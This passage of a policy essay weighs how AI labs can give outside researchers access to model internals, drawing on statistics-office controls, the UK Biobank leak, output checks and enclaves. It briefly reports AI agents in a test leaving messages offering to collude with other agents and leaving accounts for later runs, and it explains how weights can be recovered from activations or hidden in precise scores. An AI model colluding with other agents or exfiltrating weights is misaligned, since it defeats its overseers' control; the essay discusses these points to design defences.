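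| Places | 1 in 10,000 hostile | 1 in 1,000 hostile | 1 in 50 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 2% | 33% |
| 200 (20 a year for ten years) | 2% | 18% | 98% |
| 1,141 | 11% | 68% | Over 99.9% |

A small scheme is safer than a large one only if the two attract similar people. GSoC offers an attacker a few thousand dollars and access to code that is already public, whereas a place at a lab could offer a route to a frontier model. If one researcher in 18 were hostile, a scheme with 20 places would have a 68% risk of admitting at least one, the same as GSoC would if one participant in 1,000 were hostile. The risk would also rise if organisers were twice as likely to choose a hostile applicant as an honest one, perhaps because the attacker had a team to write the proposal. With 20 places and one hostile applicant in 1,000, it would go from 2% to about 4%.

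The formula also assumes independence, meaning that whether one participant is hostile has no bearing on whether another is. Attackers who work together break that assumption. Suppose the 20 researchers came as ten pairs, and each pair had a one in 1,000 chance of being entirely hostile and was otherwise entirely honest. The chance of admitting at least one attacker would fall to about 1%, but any attacker admitted would have a partner, and the two could cover for each other. In the AISI test, what happened in one run influenced later ones, even though the runs were separate tests. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

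Capping the number of participants reduces how many are likely to be hostile, but not the damage each of them can do. If one participant in 1,000 were hostile, GSoC would have 1.14 hostile contributors in a season on average, and a scheme with 20 places would have 0.02, which is 57 times fewer. The smaller scheme would have a lower expected loss only if one hostile researcher did less than 57 times as much damage as one hostile contributor. A person who stole a frontier model could easily do more damage than that.

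### Harm that nobody can undo

Debian removed the XZ Utils backdoor by reverting to an older version, which affected users installed because they wanted the bad code gone. The replacement could not recover anything an attacker had already stolen through the backdoor, but it made every system that installed it safer.

Someone who has copied a model's weights has no reason to delete the copy. The lab still has the original, so it may never learn that a copy exists. If it finds out, it can cancel the thief's account and withdraw the model from sale, but neither step affects the copy.

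A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, and defenders may fix the weaknesses it could exploit. But it keeps its dangerous abilities, and the thief can pass copies on to others.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of letting outsiders evaluate a model. The list came from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI labs. The table adds a rough judgement of what a lab could repair in each case.

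| Risk | What the lab could do afterwards | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Protect the next model better | The copy of the weights |
| Capability reconstruction (rebuilding a model's abilities from what the access reveals) | Close the account | The rebuilt model |
| Model manipulation | Restore a clean version, if it noticed the change | Decisions people made using the altered one |
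| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Retrain the model or add a filter | Misuse before the repair |
| Accidental exposure | Ask recipients to delete the material | Copies that nobody reports |
| Credential compromise (a stolen login) | Cancel the login | Anything the intruder had already taken |
| Access persistence (access that continues after it should have ended) | Close the account | Anything the person had already taken |

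Leaked knowledge falls between code and weights in how far a lab can undo the damage. If a researcher leaks a way around a safeguard, the lab can repair the model on its own servers, and the trick may soon stop working there, though it would keep working on a stolen copy, which the lab can't repair. If the researcher leaks the model's design or an unpublished training method, the lab can't make competitors forget it.

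Secrecy also makes detection harder. Freund worked for another company and had no role in XZ Utils. In the AISI incident, a member of the public suspected that Mythos 5's code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. Many such outsiders can inspect open-source code. At a lab, only a few employees could notice that a researcher was requesting more activations than the study needed, and they would usually be the people who had come to trust that researcher.

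### The case for admitting people anyway

Most people who apply to study a model will be honest, and a scheme that treats them all as spies will lose many of them. Screening also loses honest applicants, though fewer. Suppose a background check catches 80% of hostile applicants and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one applicant in 1,000 is hostile, the check would flag about 50 honest people per 1,000 applicants, and more than 98% of the people it turned away would be honest. A check for unusual travel, foreign funding or career gaps would probably flag honest immigrants and honest people without a university post more often than other honest applicants.

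Restricting access can also do harm by preventing useful research. Hurel and colleagues describe developers who restrict access because of security concerns and evaluators who lack the information they need. In the follow-up to the AISI incident, Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full written reasoning, which they say was crucial to understanding the incident. They suspected that training had rewarded Mythos 5 too strongly for finishing tasks, but they couldn't test this properly because they didn't know enough about how Anthropic had trained it. If they are right, more access might help prevent another incident.

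Labs already take this kind of risk with their own staff. Suppose 500 employees can see a model's internals and one in 1,000 of them is hostile. The chance that the lab already employs at least one attacker is about 39.4%. Adding 20 outside researchers with the same rate of hostility would raise it to about 40.6%, so a lab that worried only about the outsiders would be ignoring most of its risk.

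The comparison is less reassuring if outsiders are more likely to be hostile than employees. A lab can interview employees for weeks, watch them for years and dismiss them. It also has to give some employees deep access to build a model, but it can sell a product without admitting any outsiders. If one outsider in 50 were hostile, the combined risk would be about 60%.

The fact that most participants are honest is a strong argument for letting many people sample a model, because one bad participant among hundreds would do limited damage that the lab could mostly repair. It is a weaker argument for giving raw activations and gradients to anyone with a good record, because misjudging a single researcher could mean losing the model permanently, however honest the others were. The lab could accept more of those researchers if it limited how much each could take, whether or not they were honest.

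## Safeguards that work without trusting the researcher

National statistics offices limit what every researcher can take, honest or not. They hold tax, school and health records, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. Researchers therefore work inside secure data centres, and staff check anything a researcher wants to take away. GSoC has no such controls because its code is public. A scheme that gives access to model internals could use mentors as GSoC does, but it would also have to make theft difficult for someone a mentor wrongly trusts.

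### The Five Safes

Britain's Office for National Statistics, or ONS, runs its Secure Research Service according to a framework called the Five Safes:

- Safe people are researchers with training and accreditation.
- Safe projects are ethical, valuable studies that benefit the public.
- Safe settings are approved places with secure technology.
- Safe data are records from which staff have removed people's identities.
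- Safe outputs are results that staff have checked, so that nobody can identify a person from them.

A centre has to judge all five together, because strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The website Five Safes gives the example of a file that anyone can download. Its publisher can't control who uses it, where or why, so all the protection has to come from the data. An open-weight model is in the same position, because anyone can download its weights.

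### One project at the statistics office

Suppose an economist wants to compare the pay of former apprentices and graduates. Under ONS rules, the economist needs either a degree with a good deal of mathematics or statistics or three years of quantitative research experience. A free course covers data security and how results are checked, and ends with a test. Full accreditation lasts five years, and the economist's name normally goes on a public register.

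The project needs its own approval. Staff check that it is feasible, an ethics centre assesses it, the owners of the data may have to agree, and the UK Statistics Authority makes the decision. In the year to September 2026, project approval through ONS took a median of 50 working days, including time applicants spent answering queries. Researchers then waited a median of 17 more days for the data. The two medians add up to about 67 working days, more than the 60 in a standard GSoC project. The means were higher, at 56 and 33 days, because a few projects took much longer.

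The economist then works on the records without receiving a copy. Some datasets can be used only in a safe room, while others can be used from an approved office or from home. ONS applies the strictest location rule among a project's datasets to the whole project. The economist may use machine learning, but can't bring model files in or take them out.

Researchers working with confidential data can take results out only after a check. A table giving the average pay of two apprentices in a small town, for example, would let each work out the other's pay. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted outputs policy*, which covers research on English health records, therefore allows only aggregated results with small numbers suppressed. At the Office for National Statistics (ONS), officers check every file that researchers want to take out, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*.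 These checks can be slow, and ONS's *Service updates* for November 2023 gave a recent average of nearly 15 working days.

ONS can reopen a closed project with every file unchanged if a journal's reviewers ask for more analysis. An AI lab could offer the same only if it kept the exact version of the model the researcher used.

These rules still allow research on a large scale. In July 2026 the service had 868 current projects, not far below the number of GSoC contributors that year. Of those projects, 254 had started in the previous 12 months. According to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)*, there are more than 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of them active.

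Researchers who break the rules can lose their accreditation, and ONS's *Digital Economy Act 2017* describes criminal offences for unlawfully disclosing personal information. A search found no published count of breaches at the service, though some may have occurred.

### How records left UK Biobank

UK Biobank, which holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers, shows what can happen when a centre doesn't check outputs. From 2012 it let approved researchers download records with names removed. In 2024 it moved most of them to an online platform, where a contract and some technical controls restricted exporting individual records. Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked the files.

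In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data was for sale on a Chinese marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) traced three listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the lead researchers said that someone outside the project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, but it could not independently verify what the hospitals said.

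Vetting failed in those two cases because UK Biobank had not vetted the people who took the data. An output check could have stopped them because it doesn't depend on who is logged in. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described the weakness as "built on trust".

Without a system for checking outputs, UK Biobank suspended the platform for everyone, including honest researchers, and decided in June to keep it closed until it had one. It expected to start with manual checks, which take a lot of staff time, and to introduce automated ones in early 2027.

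Carelessness causes leaks too. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* cites earlier reports that UK Biobank data had repeatedly appeared online by accident. UK Biobank now scans for misplaced data every day, and it suspended a major American university because one researcher there had not taken enough care.

AI has had a similar leak. Meta approved the outside researchers who received its LLaMA model, but it could not control the copies. It gave them out in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel and colleagues recount.

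### Applying the five to a model

A lab could copy most of the data centre's design. The table shows how each part might work and where it would fit badly.

| | At the statistics office | At an AI lab | Where it strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Training, a test and a public register | The same, plus identity checks | Researchers use AI agents, which have no qualifications to verify |
| Projects | Ethics review and public benefit | A panel approves the question and the internals it needs | Exploratory work can't specify in advance which parts of the model matter |
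| Settings | A safe room or an approved office | The lab's servers, or a room at the lab for sensitive stages | The company under study controls the setting |
| Data | Names removed | Fewer layers, or an older or smaller model | A model has no names to remove |
| Outputs | Staff check tables and charts | Staff check scores, charts and files of activations | Nobody has an accepted test for a safe file of activations |

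Safe data is the weakest match. An economist comparing wages rarely needs anyone's name, so removing names rarely affects the research, but an interpretability researcher needs the activations themselves, which are also what a thief would want. The lab could round them or add random noise, but that might erase the faint pattern the researcher is looking for. Most of the protection for raw activations would therefore have to come from the setting and the output check.

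### Checking a file of activations

The single unit described at the start shows why activations are hard to check. It multiplied two inputs by weights of 2 and −1 and added the results. Suppose a researcher doesn't know the weights but sees that inputs of 3 and 4 give 2, and that inputs of 1 and 1 give 1:

3w₁ + 4w₂ = 2

w₁ + w₂ = 1

Two observations that look harmless are enough to work out both weights. The second equation gives w₁ = 1 − w₂. Substituting that into the first gives 3 + w₂ = 2, so w₂ = −1 and w₁ = 2.

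Working out the weights of a unit with 10,000 inputs would take 10,000 sufficiently varied observations. If the researcher could also see the outputs of every other unit that receives those inputs, the same observations would reveal those units' weights too. A language model computes new activations for each token, so one long document might supply enough observations. Rounding and the nonlinear functions between layers make the calculation harder in a real model, but it still works wherever someone can see the values immediately before and after a linear step.

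An output checker should therefore look for files that contain both sides of the same step, and count the examples. The count has to include earlier exports, because ten files of 1,000 examples can reveal as much as one file of 10,000. It also has to include other researchers' exports, in case two of them are working together.

Limiting the size of exports gives some protection even when the checker misunderstands a file. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or a million megabytes, and each researcher can export ten megabytes a day. Copying all the weights would take one person 100,000 days, and twenty people working together 5,000 days, or about 20 years of working days. UK Biobank also planned a limit on file size, according to the PHG Foundation.

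Size limits don't protect small secrets. A researcher could remember the number of layers in a model, or an unpublished training trick, because either fits in a sentence. The lab has to keep such facts off the screen unless the study needs them.

A thief could also hide data in an ordinary-looking table. An accuracy score reported to one decimal place, such as 91.3%, has only 1,001 possible values, but a score with 15 decimal places has a dozen more digits that could encode stolen data. Rounding each score to the precision the study supports prevents most of this without harming the research.

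The ONS ban on exporting model files would cause more trouble, because a probe is itself a small trained model. A researcher could publish the probe's accuracy but not the probe, so other people couldn't test whether it detected deception or only prompt length. The lab could keep the probe on its servers and let other approved researchers run it there.

A lab would need written rules for each kind of file. England's Department for Education has such rules for its data at the Office for National Statistics, including a section on specific types of output (DfE, 2026). Until researchers have tested similar rules for activations, a lab should release scores and charts routinely and treat each raw file as an exception.

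### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

In the RUSI framework, Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk, which helps a lab decide which kinds need the strongest controls. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm and an attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access makes the harm noticeably easier to cause, and a low rating means it contributes only slightly or indirectly. The table gives their ratings for three kinds of access, with a dash where they give none.

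| Risk | Querying the model | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | – | High |

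Overall, they consider changing internals the most dangerous kind of access, but the matrix puts temporary changes to activations in the same category as permanent changes to weights. Temporary changes disappear when the run ends, and they never reach customers if the researcher works on a separate copy of the model. Raw activations can leave with the researcher, so it makes sense that the illustrative ladder of access earlier releases them last, at stage 5, after letting researchers change activations at stage 4.

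The category for reading internals is just as broad, since it covers both a few activations and the full weights. A lab would have to divide it before using the matrix to set permissions. The ratings also come mainly from expert judgement and published research, because few incidents involving outside evaluators are public. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want to revise them as evidence accumulates. Google supported the project.

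The paper lists safeguards for every risk in the table except model manipulation. Against theft, it suggests systems that block exports, logs of each session and security screening of staff. Against stolen logins, it recommends hardware security keys and a check of the evaluator's own security before access begins. A large institute could pass that check more easily than a lone academic, who might have to work at the lab instead.

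A hardware key stops someone who has only a stolen password, but it wouldn't stop a researcher from lending a colleague both the password and the key. For the most sensitive stages, the lab could check the researcher's identity in person, but that would exclude people who can't travel.

### Limits on each account

The table lists five of the further safeguards that Charnock and colleagues borrow from other industries. The costs and effects on research it shows are judgements about how each safeguard would work in a 12-week project.

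| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Cost | Research it rules out or hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary accounts that close automatically | Use of the model after the project ends | Staff must renew access when a study overruns | Later replication, unless the lab reopens the account |
| Least privilege, meaning only the access a task needs | Copying of unrelated files or models | Someone must define each task and answer requests for more | Open-ended exploration |
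| Audit trails that record who did what | Undetected misuse | Storage, and staff to read the records | Tests that the lab mustn't see in advance |
| Separated duties | One person granting access and hiding its misuse | At least two people for each sensitive decision | Experiments that need new permissions every few hours |
| A liaison who coordinates the work | Confusion and risky improvised workarounds | Part of an employee's time | None directly, though the lab learns what the researcher asks |

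Audit trails prevent little unless somebody reads them promptly. UK Biobank learned of its leak from an outsider and then had to search large archives of records dating back to mid-2024, which it warned might be incomplete. A lab could use software to flag unusual requests the same day, such as a request for 50 layers when the approved study needs two.

Charnock and colleagues think safeguards like these can probably make deeper access safe enough, but acknowledge that labs may lack staff with the necessary experience and time. Standard terms would help because labs wouldn't have to negotiate each project from scratch.

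### Running the code where the model is

At stage 3 of the ladder, a researcher studies activations without receiving them. The researcher sends the lab a program that runs 2,000 prompts, reads the activations at one layer, trains a probe and measures the probe's accuracy. The lab runs the program on its own machines and sends back that measurement.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project based at Northeastern University, offers this kind of remote execution for open models. Researchers write an experiment on their own computers, and the project's servers run it on a large model and return the values they asked for, so they don't have to buy the hardware. The project shows that remote experiments on a model's internals are practical. It doesn't show that they are secure against theft of the weights, because its models are already public and it doesn't have to protect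 them.

A lab would have to add that security. The simplest way is to limit researchers to a fixed menu of operations, such as training a probe or setting part of the network to zero. Staff can check a short menu thoroughly, but it rules out new methods, which are often the reason for studying a frontier model. If researchers can run any program, somebody has to read the code and check the results, and a cleverly written program could still send out data unnoticed. A lab could start everyone on the menu and review custom code only when a study needs it.

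Remote execution prevents direct copying of the weights, but someone has to build and maintain the system. It also slows down work in which a researcher looks at some activations, notices something odd and immediately tries something else. A private workspace on the lab's servers would help, because the researcher could look at intermediate results there and staff would check only the material that leaves the workspace.

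A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps a program and its data hidden even from the machine's owner. It can also produce evidence of which program it is running. A lab could put the model in an enclave together with the researcher's secret test questions. The researcher couldn't copy the weights, and the lab couldn't read the questions and train the model to pass them.

Outputs from an enclave still need to be checked, because it will release whatever the approved program returns, even raw activations. Attackers may also be able to infer secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools of this kind need to handle large computations more efficiently. For now, enclaves suit a short, fixed test better than weeks of exploration on a frontier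 model.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse information too sensitive for auditors to see and give them a summary. That might let a researcher learn whether a training set contained certain examples without reading it. The researcher would still need to check the summary, perhaps by adding a few examples with known answers.

### Why the mentor shouldn't be the guard

A good mentor gets to know the researcher, wants the project to succeed and gives the benefit of the doubt. Each of these habits makes the mentor worse at guarding against a malicious researcher, as the xz attack showed.

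Making mentors act as guards would also spoil the mentoring. Researchers need to admit mistakes and ask naive questions, and they will do so less if their mentor can report them to security. A researcher who accidentally exported the wrong file might even hide it.

At ONS, a researcher with provisional accreditation needs a fully accredited colleague who both supervises the work and accepts responsibility for any breach. This gives the supervisor a strong reason to pay attention, but also a reason to keep quiet if something goes wrong. ONS limits this risk by having its own officers check the outputs.

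A model-access scheme could divide the work in the same way. The supervisor would advise on the study and explain why it requires access to certain model internals. A security monitor who doesn't work with the researcher would read the records and approve exports. Both would have to agree to wider access, so a friendly supervisor or a careless monitor couldn't grant it alone.

A second reviewer helps only if they make their own judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that the supervisor and the monitor would each miss one dangerous request in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the monitor trusts the supervisor's opinion, one in five still gets through. So the monitor should look at the request before hearing what the supervisor thinks of the researcher.

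The monitor needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a suspicious file, and the scheme also needs people with that knowledge as supervisors. The same people could do both jobs if they never monitored a project they supervised.

### When the controls get in the way

The most serious objection is that the lab would watch every step of a study meant to hold it to account. It could see a damaging result weeks before publication and prepare a reply or change the model so that the problem no longer appeared. It could also call an embarrassing chart a security risk. ONS usually has less at stake when an economist studies apprentices' pay, so its record shows that a data centre can support research, but not that a lab would treat researchers fairly.

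Delays could do as much harm as refusals. On the ladder, results leave the lab's systems at stages 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the researcher had to wait 15 working days each time, the waits would total 60 working days, as long as the whole project. A two-day limit on each wait would reduce the total to eight days.

Some changes would protect the research without weakening security. The outside administrator could employ the output checkers, who would work at the lab but not report to it. They would judge only what a file could reveal about the model's internals, and give a written reason for each refusal. The lab could let its security staff read the audit trail while denying access to the teams that train and promote the model. It could also give the researcher a digital fingerprint of the weights at the start, and an enclave could later confirm that the model had not changed.

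With those changes, most planned studies could still be done under strict controls. For example, a researcher could find out whether suppressing one pattern makes a model misbehave without having a copy of the model. Exploratory research would be harder, because the useful discovery may be something nobody thought to request. To support such work, a scheme would have to give at least a few researchers a private workspace with broad read access and very tight limits on exports.

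Controls should also match the stage of access. A researcher who only samples a public model doesn't need a safe room, and requiring one would take staff time away from supervising access to raw activations.

### Starting with open models

The easiest way to avoid these burdens is to start with a model whose weights are already public. Researchers can test their code on it, look at every activation and publish everything, including the probe. Nobody has to guard the weights, and anyone can repeat the work. A researcher in the scheme also gains no new power to do harm, because anyone can already download the model. Criminals can still misuse open models. Hurel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a cybercrime tool built on one.

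The first stage of the ladder, in which researchers use only open models, already works without trusting them. If 40 of 100 proposed studies could be done entirely on open models, the lab would have to supervise only 60. Researchers on those 60 would arrive with working code, so they would need fewer days of sensitive access. Passing this stage shows skill but not honesty, so the lab shouldn't relax later controls for those who pass.

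Researchers can't answer questions about a particular company's closed model by studying open models. A probe that detects deception in an open model may fail on a closed one with different training, and the most capable closed model may behave in ways that no open model does. A lab's claims about its safety training have to be tested on the model that received that training. Outsiders limited to open models could develop better methods but could never use them to check those claims.

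A lab could offer a smaller or older model from the same family as an intermediate step. It would share more of the frontier model's design and training than an open model does, and its theft would harm the lab less. The researcher could use it to find out whether the method carries over, and would need the newest model only for the final test. However, the older model's activations may reveal design choices that the lab still uses, so it would need the same output checks, even if the lab set looser limits on how much each researcher could export.
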